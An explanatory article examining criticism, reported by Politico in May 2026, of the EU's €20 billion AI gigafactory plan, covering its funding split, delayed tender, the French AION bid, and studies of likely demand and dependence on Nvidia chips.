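# Criticism of the EU's €20 billion AI gigafactory plan in May 2026

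## The plan for AI gigafactories up to May 2026

The European Union uses the term "AI gigafactory" for a very large computing centre that builds and runs artificial intelligence models. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission (the EU's executive), announced a €20 billion plan for these centres in Paris in February 2025. Private companies would pay for most of it, with public support. By 3 May 2026 the EU had neither chosen a site nor opened a competition for one. That day Politico reported that lawmakers and experts doubted whether the centres would have users, be worth the money, or help Europe compete with the United States and China. On 20 May a French consortium named AION presented a candidacy worth about €10 billion. Much of the dispute is about what the plan promised and who was to pay for it.

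### Chips, training and inference

"Compute" is the processing capacity that AI uses. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images on a screen. Drawing images and running AI models both require huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions, and a GPU does thousands of these at once. EU documents tend to use the broader term "AI processor", which includes chips of other designs. The American company Nvidia makes most of these chips, and its successive models differ so much in speed that the number of processors alone is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore often convert that number into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (on sale since 2022) that would have the same computing power.

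The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) divides the development and use of an AI model into stages, of which training and inference matter most here. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, software feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process until the model has gone through trillions of words. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. Between the two there is often fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a model to a particular use.

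Training a large model takes many chips because a single chip has too little memory and would take too long. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills the memory of about 25 H100s, and training needs several times that space for its working figures. A single H100 running at a realistic 40% of its peak speed would need roughly 8,000 years for a training run of 10^26 operations, a size that the largest runs had reached by 2025. A hundred thousand H100s would need about a month, but they have to work as one machine. Each chip, or group of chips, computes corrections to the model from its own share of the data, and the system has to combine these corrections before the next batch can start, so slow connections leave expensive chips idle. Inference needs far less coordination, because a small group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model and answer requests on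 its own, and the copies can sit in different cities.

Operators also describe a centre by the electricity it uses. A recent chip, with its share of networking and cooling, uses very roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them use 150 to 200 megawatts. Press reports often describe a gigafactory as a one-gigawatt site, which is 1,000 megawatts, or about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Commission instead measured gigafactories by their number of processors.

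### The AI Factories

The gigafactories grew out of a smaller programme. Since 2018 the EU and its member states have bought supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body they fund with private partners. In 2024 the Commission began to direct this network towards AI. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* describes an AI Factory as a set of services around a supercomputer suited to AI. The services are computing time, technical support and skills training, and they are free for small companies and start-ups. EuroHPC picked seven sites in late 2024 and six more in March 2025. EuroHPC JU (2025) announced the last six that October, bringing the total to 19. Thirteen "antennas" in other places give users remote access to a factory's supercomputer.

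Of the 19 AI Factories, three rely on large EuroHPC supercomputers in Germany, France and Greece, one on an upgrade of MareNostrum 5 in Spain, and fifteen on new AI-optimised systems (Axner, 2026). The largest were to have up to 25,000 advanced processors. In April 2025 the Commission still said these machines had an essential part in training the current generation of models. Nine months later the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) described even the most advanced AI Factories as suited to "mainly middle-range AI models". It stated that frontier models, the most capable of their time, need three to four times as many processors.

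Figures for the programme's cost differ in what they include. Von der Leyen spoke in Paris of investing €10 billion in the AI Factories. Two months later, the Action Plan used the same sum for supercomputing infrastructure and AI Factories together, from 2021 to 2027. For the factories and their antennas alone, EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* gives a little over €2.6 billion from the EU and the participating countries.

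### The February 2025 announcement and its €20 billion

Von der Leyen announced the gigafactories on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, a few weeks after the American Stargate project had promised $500 billion for data centres. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the plan was for four gigafactories, each with around 100,000 latest-generation chips, about four times as many as an AI Factory. By April the plan was for "up to 5", and most later accounts give the number as four or five.

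The centres would specialise in training the most complex models and be open to companies of any size. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen wanted to repeat the success of CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva where scientists from many countries share one very large machine. The plan soon expanded beyond training. By May 2025 EuroHPC was describing centres that would also deploy models, and the regulation of January 2026 defines a gigafactory as a facility for the complete life of very large models, "from development to large-scale inference". This matters for the criticism because a centre that makes sense for one of these uses may be a poor investment for the other.

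The largest figure announced that day was €200 billion, the target for InvestAI, the Commission's investment programme for AI as a whole. Of this, €150 billion was money that international investors had "earmarked" over five years for the "EU AI Champions Initiative", which more than 60 European companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French model developer Mistral AI, had just launched, as Fortune (2025) reported. Von der Leyen offered to add the other €50 billion.

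The €200 billion included €20 billion for gigafactories, which the Commission called "a new European fund". The same announcement explained that the EU budget would "derisk" the investment of others, at first with money from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, but many readers thought the EU would spend the €20 billion itself. Investors in such a fund hold layers with different risks and returns. If public money takes the first losses, a bank or pension fund can hold a safer layer and is more willing to join. By April the Commission's wording was more careful: it would develop the InvestAI facility with the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, with "a view to mobilise" €20 billion. That total counts all the money that goes into the projects, including private capital, bank loans and national subsidies. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?*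 puts the EU money that the 2026 regulation channels to the gigafactories at up to €4.12 billion, about a fifth of the €20 billion.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories* (2025), a draft set of slides for EuroHPC's governing board dated 22 May 2025, showed most clearly how the cost would be divided. Grants from the EU and the member states could cover up to 35% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure. Industry and investors would pay at least 65% of the capital cost and all of the running costs. This split is the origin of the formula "one third public, two thirds private", which is a fair summary of the construction cost but misleading about the total cost, which includes running costs.

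If five centres shared the €20 billion equally, each would have €4 billion of computing infrastructure. The public grant for each centre could reach €1.4 billion. The owners would have to raise the other €2.6 billion and then pay for electricity, staff and repairs for as long as the centre ran, so the grant would cover well under a third of the lifetime cost. Some of the owners' share could also come from public institutions, because the slides allowed for loans and equity from the EIB group and national promotional banks, although these would expect their money back.

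In return for the grants, public bodies, researchers, start-ups and smaller companies would get a share of the processor time proportional to the public contribution. The consortium's income would depend on selling the rest at market prices. The slides also included an alternative in which public bodies would buy guaranteed hours at market prices instead of paying grants, and the eventual tender is based on a purchase of that kind.

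### From expressions of interest to a late tender

The Commission first opened a call for expressions of interest in building such a centre, which it published with the Action Plan on 9 April 2025 and closed on 20 June. The European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025) reports 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, with plans to buy at least three million GPUs. heise online's *76 interested parties want to build AI gigafactories in the EU* reports that the proposals total more than €230 billion, over eleven times the €20 billion facility.

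These numbers became the Commission's preferred evidence of demand, but they have limits. The proposals were not binding, and the Commission kept the respondents' names confidential. It described them as data centre operators, telecoms companies, power suppliers, technology partners and investors. These are mostly firms that would build, equip or finance a gigafactory rather than rent time on one. Three million GPUs across 60 sites also averages only 50,000 a site, half the intended size, though three million was a minimum and some sites may have been far larger than others. Interest had fallen by June 2026, when Clubic's *Pourquoi l'Europe mise gros sur ses futures gigafactories d'IA* put the likely number of actual bids at only about ten.

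The formal call was due in the last quarter of 2025, but it first needed a new legal basis because EuroHPC's founding regulation did not provide sufficient means to support gigafactories. On 4 December, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, signed a memorandum with the EIB, which agreed to advise prospective builders. She conceded that the call would be late. *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026* (Orru, 2025) reported that the legal work was still going on and that she now expected the call in January or February and a result by the summer. She also acknowledged that Europe could not yet make the chips and would buy them from outside.

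The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the regulation on 16 January 2026 with every delegation in favour. It came into force on 20 January, and the European Commission promised in *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities* (2026) that the call would open in the first quarter, but it missed that date too. When Politico's article appeared in May, Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* described the call as "delayed twice" and still due in the spring, but it did not open then either. Maria Nowicka, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told the press that she had lost count of the postponements.

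### AION's candidacy

AION presented itself in Paris on 20 May 2026. Its eight founding members are the telecoms group Iliad and its cloud subsidiary Scaleway, the telecoms company Orange, the electricity company EDF, the investment firm Ardian, the supercomputer maker Bull, and the consultancies Capgemini and Artefact. With partners such as Hugging Face, which runs a library of open AI models, and the research laboratory Kyutai, the group came to 28 companies, according to Maddyness' *Iliad brings Orange, EDF, Hugging Face, Kyutai, Quandela and Artefact together* (2026). Mistral was not among them, though talks were under way. The project would cost about €10 billion, of which Iliad was ready to put up €4 billion, and would eventually reach one gigawatt across several sites in France. The first stage would be about 100 megawatts, enough for perhaps 50,000 to 65,000 recent chips, fewer than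 the 100,000 the Commission had in mind. Benoît Gaillochet of Ardian told Reuters that the French project alone could cost the equivalent of half the EU's fund. He was comparing sizes, and the Reuters report by Crellin and Marchandon quoted no request for a particular sum, but Techzine wrote that the project could "account for about half" of the fund, which sounds like a claim on €10 billion of European money. Gaillochet expected the financing to come from private investors and bank loans as well as the EU. Under the original rules, grants could not have exceeded €3.5 billion even if the whole €10 billion had gone on computing infrastructure.

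The press release that EDF and its partners issued in May speaks of "an ambitious bid for France", but EuroHPC did not open the tender until 30 July, ten weeks later, as EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) records. In May, AION had only declared that it would compete. Scaleway had voiced the same ambition a year before, and the new element was the weight of the companies now behind it. Thomas Reynaud, Iliad's chief executive, said that the group wanted public orders, not subsidies, and hoped for several hundred million euros' worth from the Commission and the French government if it won. LeMagIT's *Gigafactories IA en Europe* said the business model would remain speculative until the final text of the tender appeared.

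## The criticisms Politico reported and the Commission's answers

The lack of a clear business model was also the first complaint in Politico's article of 3 May 2026. The critics it cited were Sergey Lagodinsky and Eva Maydell, both members of the European Parliament (MEPs); a group of 18 MEPs; Nicoleta Kyosovska, of a Brussels think tank; and Jeff Campbell, an executive at the American network equipment maker Cisco. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, defended the plan.

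Much of the article's circulation was in translation. The fullest versions are ERR's *Politico*, from the Estonian public broadcaster; Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), from a Greek business newspaper; and mitk.am's *ԵՄ կողմից 20 միլիարդ եվրո արժողությամբ հսկայական արհեստական բանականության համակարգչային կենտրոններ կառուցելու* (2026), in Armenian, which reads like unedited machine translation. Where Maydell urges Europe to look beyond LLMs (large language models), the Armenian text has "master of laws", the law degree. The three versions nevertheless agree on who said what and which sentences were Politico's own.

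Kyosovska appears to be the only critic Politico interviewed. Lagodinsky spoke at a recent event in Brussels, Maydell in a debate in February, and Campbell at a roundtable the same month. The 18 MEPs had submitted a question to the Commission, but none of the three versions gives the date. In February the Commission was still promising to open the tender by the end of March, so Maydell and Campbell were criticizing the plan itself, not the missed deadline.

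Politico called the criticism widespread, but at most 20 of the Parliament's 720 members appear in the article, and a journalist chose them. Quotations like these are good evidence of what well-placed people doubted and had failed to find out, but poor evidence about the market. If an MEP asks what the centres are for and gets no answer, their supporters may have explained them badly even if customers exist.

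The article contains four claims: the centres would have too few users, they would be poor value for money, the plan is too small to close the gap with the United States and China, and it would leave Europe dependent on American chips. Evidence for one claim often has no bearing on another, since a centre could have enough users and still run entirely on American chips.

### Too few users

Lagodinsky, a German Green, said that nobody could explain to him the business case for the gigafactories. People had told him that Europe simply needed more compute, and when he asked what for, they replied that it did not matter. The translations differ on what was missing. ERR refers to a business plan, which would show how the owners earn their money back, while the Greek newspaper refers to a business logic, which is closer to a reason for building the centres at all. The broader Greek wording fits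 his anecdote better. A Croatian summary, tportal's *Europski AI plan na udaru kritika*, presents the remark as something he told Politico, which makes it look like a considered statement to the press.

Kyosovska, a research assistant at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), had written about the plan with a colleague in *EU plans for AI (giga)factories* (Renda and Kyosovska, 2025). She told Politico that the audience for the gigafactories was much less clear than for smaller centres. She said Europe did not have that many AI companies, only Mistral. This is an exaggeration if taken literally, since many European companies build AI products. Politico made a narrower claim in its own words, that no European company apart from Mistral could develop models that needed so much computing power to train. It also noted that Mistral was already building its own data centres.

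Even the narrower version concerns only training. A gigafactory that also sells inference could serve any company or public office that runs AI models in volume, even one that never trains them. The January 2026 regulation already allowed this use, and in April Euractiv reported that the Commission was considering a role for inference alongside the original training centres, according to mitk.am's Armenian translation, *Սուվերեն պատասխանատվություն․ Եվրոպական չեմպիոնն իր գործն է անում* (2026). Kyosovska's remark is therefore a stronger objection to the plan von der Leyen announced in 2025 than to the one the EU was preparing by the spring of 2026.

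Like Politico, Euractiv had asked whom the gigafactories were really for and had found only one European company still in the race to build general-purpose models. Mistral answered neither outlet, although Politico had asked directly whether it intended to use the gigafactories. Its silence suggests that the company was not counting on them, but it is not a refusal, and within three weeks Mistral was in talks with the AION consortium.

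Regnier responded to doubts about demand by saying that the 76 expressions of interest showed significant market demand beginning to emerge. The Commission had made this argument from the start. Virkkunen spoke of "massive interest" when she presented the count on 30 June 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen welcomes “massive interest” in setting up artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’*. Regnier later told Science|Business that the submissions were a "powerful signal" and came from "industry leaders, investors and member states", a description that does not mention customers. Kyosovska was doubtful, telling the same outlet that the firms might just be "following the hype" and assuming that more compute still meant better models.

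None of the accounts of the article includes a reply to her from Regnier that lists organisations ready to rent processor time or estimates the hours they would need. The Commission's main evidence was still the count of proposals, which was ten months old by May 2026.

Others had reached Lagodinsky's view separately. The essay *The AI Gigafactory* describes a roundtable in Amsterdam on 10 March 2026 where four experts all agreed that the business side of the plan lacked a clear justification. A year earlier, Reuters had reported similar doubts among experts in an article republished by Allwork.Space as *Experts Cast Doubt On EU’s $20 Billion Goal To Become Future Home* (2025). The plan was about a month old, and the Commission had not yet invited expressions of interest or missed a deadline, so these doubts cannot have been a reaction to the later delays. The Commission therefore had more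 than a year to prepare a fuller answer.

### Poor value for money

According to the headline in the Armenian version, critics accused the EU of wasting €20 billion on its dreams of AI computing. Politico described the €20 billion as a fund the EU had set up to finance its share of the projects. This is a common misreading of the February 2025 announcement. Under the grant rules proposed that year, public grants could have totaled at most €7 billion, so private owners would bear much of the loss if a gigafactory stood empty, though it would still be an expensive mistake.

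Nobody in the article calculated the plan's value. That would require the cost of an hour of processor time, the share of hours that customers would use, and some idea of what else the money could buy. Lagodinsky complained that he could not find the reasoning, not that he had checked it and found it wrong.

Maydell, a Bulgarian MEP, came closest to proposing a better use for the money. She told the February debate that Europe could never compete with the investments already made in the United States, and that its strategic strengths lay beyond large language models. She argued that these models could draft text but were not optimised for tasks that could benefit European industry, such as developing new battery technologies. Politico noted that she stopped short of saying the gigafactories had the wrong focus. She asked the Commission to think about the project's "end state", meaning what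 it should finally achieve.

Politico introduced Maydell's remarks by writing that Mistral's construction plans had strengthened calls for the Commission to focus on industry rather than on rivals to ChatGPT. The dates only partly support this. Mistral announced its Swedish investment in February but raised the money for its site near Paris at the end of March, after she had spoken. She may already have held this view.

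Her argument also doesn't settle whether the EU needs gigafactories. An AI model that searches for battery materials runs on GPUs too, and the same centre could serve both a chemicals company and a chatbot developer, but the size of their jobs would differ. If most industrial models need hundreds or a few thousand chips, several medium-sized centres would serve them as well as one with 100,000 chips, and would probably be closer to the factories that use them. The line between the two kinds of AI is also less sharp than she implied, because general language models can write simulation code and help plan experiments.

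In a December 2025 commentary, CEPS (2025) argued more bluntly for spending the money differently. It said Europe should "abandon any dreams for AGI leadership" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people across most mental tasks). Instead, it wanted the EU to decide which AI capabilities it needs and steer the gigafactories towards them, for example towards safer and more reliable systems. CEPS would still build the centres but criticises the plan's purpose, and Maydell's remarks are closer to that criticism than to the headline's charge of waste.

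### Too small to catch up

Campbell, who leads Cisco's government strategy, said that the sums invested in other parts of the world were on a completely different scale, and that it might be a good idea to consider doubling the European sum. Cisco sells networking equipment for data centres, so it stands to gain from a larger programme, though that doesn't make his comparison wrong. Even a doubled plan of €40 billion would be only about a tenth of Stargate's $500 billion.

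Politico wrote that "others" considered the plan too small and too late, but it quoted only Campbell for this claim. tportal turned one executive's tentative suggestion into a shared demand, writing that "critics" advised the Commission to double the sum for a start. Infostart's Hungarian summary, *20 milliárd eurót költene az AI-ra az EU* (2026), presents the judgement that the plan is too small and too late as Politico's own.

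Politico used two measures of scale, and the plan looks large by only one of them. It wrote that a gigafactory with 100,000 GPUs would rival some of the world's leading projects, such as OpenAI's Stargate site in Norway, and it compared the whole €20 billion plan with the $500 billion American programme. The comparison with Norway concerns the size of a single site, which matters for training one large model. Campbell was talking about total investment, which determines how many models a region can train and how many users it can serve.

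Politico also wrote that the EU was already behind the United States and China because of its strong focus on regulating technology, and that an inefficient computing plan would set it back further. The Greek, Estonian and Armenian versions of the article present this as Politico's own view, without a source, while Infostart attributes the warning about an inefficient plan to the critics. None of the people Politico quoted blamed regulation. Maydell and Campbell pointed to the size of foreign investment, and Kyosovska to the shortage of companies. Regulation may have contributed to both problems. Techzine, reporting on the article, noted a recent warning from Siemens that EU rules were pushing its AI spending out of Europe. But one company's complaint about rules that affect it is weak evidence that regulation explains the whole gap.

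In these accounts, Regnier did not respond to the criticism of the plan's size. He would have found it hard to satisfy all the critics. Maydell and Campbell both noted that American companies spend far more, but Maydell concluded that Europe should look for other strengths, while Campbell concluded that it should consider spending more. If Kyosovska is right that only one European company could use such centres, a bigger budget would leave more chips idle. It would also buy more American chips, which is the opposite of what the 18 MEPs wanted.

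One could reconcile these views by arguing that plentiful, cheap compute might persuade new companies to train large models in Europe, or stop existing ones from leaving. The plan would then have few users today because it was too small or had come too late. Nobody quoted in the article made that argument. Politico's summary, that the EU risked putting €20 billion into an effort that would fail to help it compete, therefore combines objections that call for different remedies.

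### Dependence on American chips

The group of 18 MEPs warned the Commission that the data centre space was "concentrated and dominated by a single supplier", in the English wording of The Next Web's *GPUaaS is reinforcing the illusion of European AI sovereignty* (2026). They asked how the Commission intended to use the gigafactories to reduce Europe's strategic dependencies. Politico supplied the name Nvidia, which is not in the quoted words. The Next Web also attributes to the MEPs a warning that the centres could deepen Europe's dependence on American chips, but in fuller versions of Politico's article that sentence is Politico's summary of unnamed people's concerns. The MEPs' quoted question was more open and allowed for a good answer.

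Their question has a strong factual basis. The Next Web puts Nvidia's share of the AI GPU market at roughly 85%. Three weeks before Politico's article, *EU’s AI ‘gigafactories’ project plagued by tech and budgetary bottlenecks* (Bertuzzi and Crofts, 2026) had reported that dependence on Nvidia could undermine the project's strategic goals. Governments shared the worry. Digital Watch's *France pushes EU AI gigafactories to support European technology* reports that France wanted the centres to test and scale up European technology more than to increase demand for hardware from companies such as Nvidia.

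Regnier declined to address the concerns about Nvidia directly, but said the gigafactories would strengthen European sovereignty by avoiding reliance on American infrastructure. "This is not just about raw compute power, it's about sovereign compute," he said, in Techzine's English wording. He added that European industry and researchers were explicitly asking for places where their strategic data and their own models would be "fully protected under European law, without the possibility of third country interference". This was the closest he came to telling Lagodinsky what the compute was for and who wanted it. The accounts name no company or laboratory that had made such a request.

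Regnier's answer and the MEPs' question concern different kinds of dependence. Regnier had in mind the protection of data, since a foreign government has less legal hold over data in a centre owned by a European company than over data held by an American cloud company. But if the centre runs on Nvidia chips, its owner has to buy new ones from Nvidia when they wear out or fall behind, at Nvidia's prices and subject to American export rules. Protecting the data under European law would not remove this dependence on Nvidia, which is the kind the MEPs asked about.

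The Commission's answer to the MEPs' question, given on its page about the gigafactories, is that "predictable, large-scale demand" will encourage companies to design AI processors in Europe and, "in due course", to make them there. For this to work, the operators would have to buy European processors once they existed, and the first centres would open long before then. The plan would therefore increase purchases from American suppliers now in the hope of reducing them later. After the tender opened, the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reported that part of the procurement might go to European start-ups, and that the Commission had signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to their hardware. Buying from all three would reduce Europe's dependence on any single supplier, but not its dependence on the United States.

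Virkkunen was more open about the problem than Regnier, and had conceded it in December 2025, five months before he avoided the subject. On 10 November 2026, at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon, Politico asked her about Europe's reliance on Nvidia, which had just opened an internal investigation into whether a Chinese intelligence operation had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. She said the EU should work only with very trusted partners on such technology, a remark that Money.pl's *Bruksela reaguje na skandal wokół szefa Nvidii* (2026) also reported. According to a fuller account in Arabic, elbalad.news' *مسئولة أوروبية*, she said Europe relied heavily on a small number of American companies for AI chips and needed to build its own capacity to design and make them over the coming years. She said the United States was traditionally the EU's closest partner in security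 and technology, but did not say whether the affair had changed her view of Nvidia.

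## Studies of who would use the computing power

Kyosovska's doubts about users date from the paper she wrote with Andrea Renda for CEPS in November 2025. They mainly examined whether the EU was building its AI Factories near the researchers and companies who would use them, and drew lessons for the gigafactories, which had no sites yet. They covered the 13 factories that EuroHPC had chosen before October 2025.

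### The map of the AI Factories

Renda and Kyosovska scored European regions on an "AI ecosystem index", which adds up scientific publications on AI, AI patents and venture capital for AI start-ups since 2021, each scaled from 0 to 100. The leading regions include those around London, Paris, Munich, Eindhoven and Stockholm. Only three of the 13 factories are in the top 20 regions: one near Paris, one in Stuttgart and one in Jülich, near Cologne.

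The factories matched existing computing capacity somewhat better. Using data on GPU clusters from the research group Epoch AI, the authors found five more factories in regions that already had a lot of it, such as those around Barcelona and Bologna. Part of this match is circular, because nine of the 13 factories were being built at sites with a EuroHPC supercomputer, which raises the region's score.

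Norway, Sweden and Finland did best in a national index of electricity prices, renewable power and carbon emissions. Only the Swedish factory, and to some extent the Finnish one, could expect electricity prices close to those at large American and Chinese sites. Inventors in most pairs of factory regions had produced no patents together, so a network of factories would have to build cooperation almost from nothing.

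The paper's title asks whether the centres will be "sanctuaries of innovation, or cathedrals in the desert". The authors don't explain the second phrase, an old Italian expression for the big steel and chemical plants built in southern Italy after the Second World War with few suppliers or related firms around them. For the AI Factories, the desert would be a region with a supercomputer and hardly any AI companies.

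The comparison is limited because, as the paper acknowledges, people don't have to live near a supercomputer to use it. American companies, for example, have many of their researchers around San Francisco and Seattle but many of their data centres in Virginia and Texas. The map is therefore good evidence against the Commission's promise that the factories would become "dynamic ecosystems" that attract talent, but weak evidence that the factories would stand idle.

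The paper has much less information about demand. Its main statistic is that 13.5% of European companies, and about 41% of large ones, used AI in 2024. The overall share rose to about 20% in 2025. Most of these companies probably use finished products, so even a sharp rise in adoption would bring a gigafactory more customers for inference than for training. The paper does not include an estimate of how many hours of processor time anyone would need.

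The LUMI supercomputer in Finland runs on AMD chips, and a developer who had built a model there would have trouble moving it to the Nvidia machines in Spain or Italy. The factories are therefore less of a shared resource than their number suggests. The paper predicted that the gigafactories would rely almost entirely on Nvidia and on CUDA, its proprietary software for programming GPUs. It recommended using several chip suppliers and open software, and forming partnerships with South Korea and Japan for memory chips.

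They also wanted the EU to fund alternatives to today's generative AI, such as neuromorphic chips, which imitate the signalling of brain cells and use little power, and neuro-symbolic AI, which combines patterns learned from data with explicit rules. These proposals don't amount to cancelling the gigafactories. Six weeks before Politico's article, Kyosovska (2026), in the slides for a talk, *Sanctuaries of innovation or cathedrals in the desert?*, still recommended building them, in the regions with the best energy conditions.

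### Two ways to fill a gigafactory

A second study, *Built for Purpose?* (Hess and Sieker, 2025), looked at how private companies find enough customers to keep such centres busy. It is a policy brief from the think tank Interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The owner of a large centre has spent billions on chips that lose value whether or not anyone uses them. The owner can sign up an anchor customer, a large buyer whose advance commitment makes the project easier to finance, or rent capacity to many smaller customers.

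To see which approach was common, Hess and Sieker listed existing and planned clusters in the United States and Europe and who used each one, aiming to cover those with more than 30,000 GPUs. Many of the largest American centres served a single AI developer. Google, Meta and xAI had built their own, while OpenAI and Anthropic had signed up for centres that other companies were building. Customers with smaller needs mostly rented from the big cloud companies or from "neoclouds", newer firms that specialise in renting out GPUs.

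Hess and Sieker then counted the developers that might play the same role in Europe. They took Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations and added three recent ones. By October 2025 there were 36 such models, of which 28 were American, six were Asian and two were European, both trained by Mistral. They concluded that an anchor customer was very unlikely in Europe and that a gigafactory would have to pool demand from many companies, start-ups and universities.

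That would change the centres' purpose, since such customers do not train frontier models. It would also put the gigafactories in competition with neoclouds, which are often cheaper and rent by the hour. Some neoclouds, such as Nebius in the Netherlands, are European, so customers who want to avoid American companies would not have to use a gigafactory. Hess and Sieker thought a gigafactory would have to offer more than processor time, for example setup help, ready-made software and continuing support. Hess told Science|Business that the original goal of training frontier models in five centres was "no longer really on the table, at least in the short-term". She advised the EU to start with modest capacity and adjust it later.

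The brief has stronger evidence about which users are missing than about how much demand remains. It gives no chip count for more than half of the clusters it lists, and many of those clusters had only been announced. It lists 500,000 H100-equivalents for Mistral at a campus near Paris in 2026, while the site near Paris that Mistral financed that March was to have about 14,000 GPUs. The brief's two scenarios include no prices, hours or probabilities. Hess and Sieker acknowledged that smaller users' needs were hard to assess and asked the EU to require bidders to estimate them.

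A developer can also pass the threshold of 10^25 operations without using enough computing power to be an anchor customer. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model to pass it, and according to an estimate that Hess and Sieker cite, 100,000 H100s could repeat its training in four days. A developer could therefore qualify for the list by using a gigafactory for a few days and leave it free for the rest of the year. The American labs fill their data centres because they also run huge numbers of experiments and answer requests from hundreds of millions of users.

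### Whether Europe has only Mistral

Kyosovska's remark that Europe had only Mistral leaves out several developers that had trained sizeable models from scratch by 2026. Black Forest Labs in Freiburg makes image generators, and DeepL in Cologne makes translation models. Advanced Machine Intelligence, which the French researcher Yann LeCun founded in Paris after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Other developers, including the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, the Latvian company Tilde, and the group of Swiss institutions that made Apertus, have trained language models on public supercomputers.

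Apertus shows how far these projects are from needing a gigafactory. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, a little over half of Hess and Sieker's threshold. The developers used about 4,000 Nvidia chips, a sixth of the number planned for the largest AI Factories.

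Renda and Kyosovska named two earlier open models, BLOOM and Falcon, as proof that Europe could train large models when it pooled money and compute. But Falcon came from a research institute in Abu Dhabi. BLOOM is a better example, because an international team trained it on a French public supercomputer in 2022, but it needed only 384 GPUs. In March 2026, EuroHPC's slides *High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) still described the gigafactories as a place for models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". Such models would be more than a thousand times the size of Apertus, and no European developer was known to be planning one that large.

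Politico's narrower claim that only Mistral could develop models that need so much computing power is therefore fairly well supported for language models. LeCun's company might become a second such developer, but it was too new in 2026 to tell.

Mistral was meanwhile paying for its own data centres. It planned to invest €1.2 billion in Sweden and had borrowed $830 million for the site near Paris. The Paris site's 14,000 GPUs are a seventh of the number planned for a gigafactory. If they are Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, each with roughly the computing power of two and a half H100s, they equal about 35,000 H100s. Hess and Sieker define a gigafactory as 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the site would have about a third of a gigafactory's computing power.

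These projects support both sides of the argument. They show that a European developer needs a lot of compute and that lenders expect it to pay its debts, so there is some demand. But Mistral found the money without a gigafactory, and 2028 is the earliest that one is likely to open, according to *The AI Gigafactory*, the essay on the Amsterdam roundtable. A company that owns a data centre can still rent more compute, and Renda and Kyosovska list Mistral among the customers of CoreWeave, an American neocloud with sites in Europe. Mistral might well rent from a gigafactory too, but it could compare offers and leave for a cheaper one, so a gigafactory that depended mainly on Mistral would have little bargaining power.

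### Hours of use on the public supercomputers

The closest evidence of actual demand comes from EuroHPC's own supercomputers. Between December 2021 and 2025, before its largest machine, JUPITER, arrived, EuroHPC awarded about 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects. A node is one server with several processors, so the average project received about 62,000 server-hours. These awards are solid evidence that European researchers want supercomputing time when it is free, but much weaker evidence that they want it for large AI models. Two-thirds of the nodes had no GPUs, and many of the projects were simulations in fields such as physics and climate science. Projects also do not always use all the hours they receive.

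The AI Factories have a separate, faster route for companies. LUMI's operators offer small AI companies three kinds of free access. Beginners can get a small amount of time within two working days, and experienced users can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours within four working days through the Fast Lane track. Anyone who needs more has to apply by a fixed date. *High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* gives longer review times for scientists, about a month for AI projects and four to six months for the largest allocations. These are the processing times the rules allow, so a short one doesn't mean that demand is low. A growing backlog of companies asking for more than 50,000 hours would be better evidence for larger centres.

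The size of these grants shows how much new demand a gigafactory would need. If 100,000 processors are busy 70% of the time, they deliver about 613 million processor-hours a year. The table shows how many customers of each kind would use all of those hours. The small job and the heavy training job follow the ranges Hess and Sieker give for light and heavy workloads.

| Customer | Processor-hours each | Number needed per year |
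|---|---|---|
| Small job: 30 GPUs for three days | 2,160 | about 280,000 |
| Largest Fast Lane grant | 50,000 | about 12,000 |
| Company running models on 100 GPUs all year | 876,000 | 700 |
| Heavy training job: 2,000 GPUs for six weeks | about 2 million | about 300 |

One Fast Lane grant would use the whole centre's capacity for half an hour. Start-ups with projects of that size could not fill one gigafactory, let alone five. Companies and public offices that run AI models all day are a more promising market. Five centres would need about 3,500 customers using 100 GPUs each, and the EU has roughly 50,000 companies with 250 or more employees. But few companies need 100 GPUs around the clock today, and those that do already have a supplier.

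### Industrial and specialised AI

Several critics wanted the EU to choose a different kind of AI, which would also change who used the computing power. In *What if generative AI is reaching its limits?*, a short note from the European Parliament's research service, Kemp (2025) argued that language models make things up, reason unreliably and cannot explain their answers, and that more data and computing power might not fix these problems. Kemp criticised the Commission for spending mostly on applications of generative AI, such as the €700 million GenAI4EU programme, and called for more research on alternatives.

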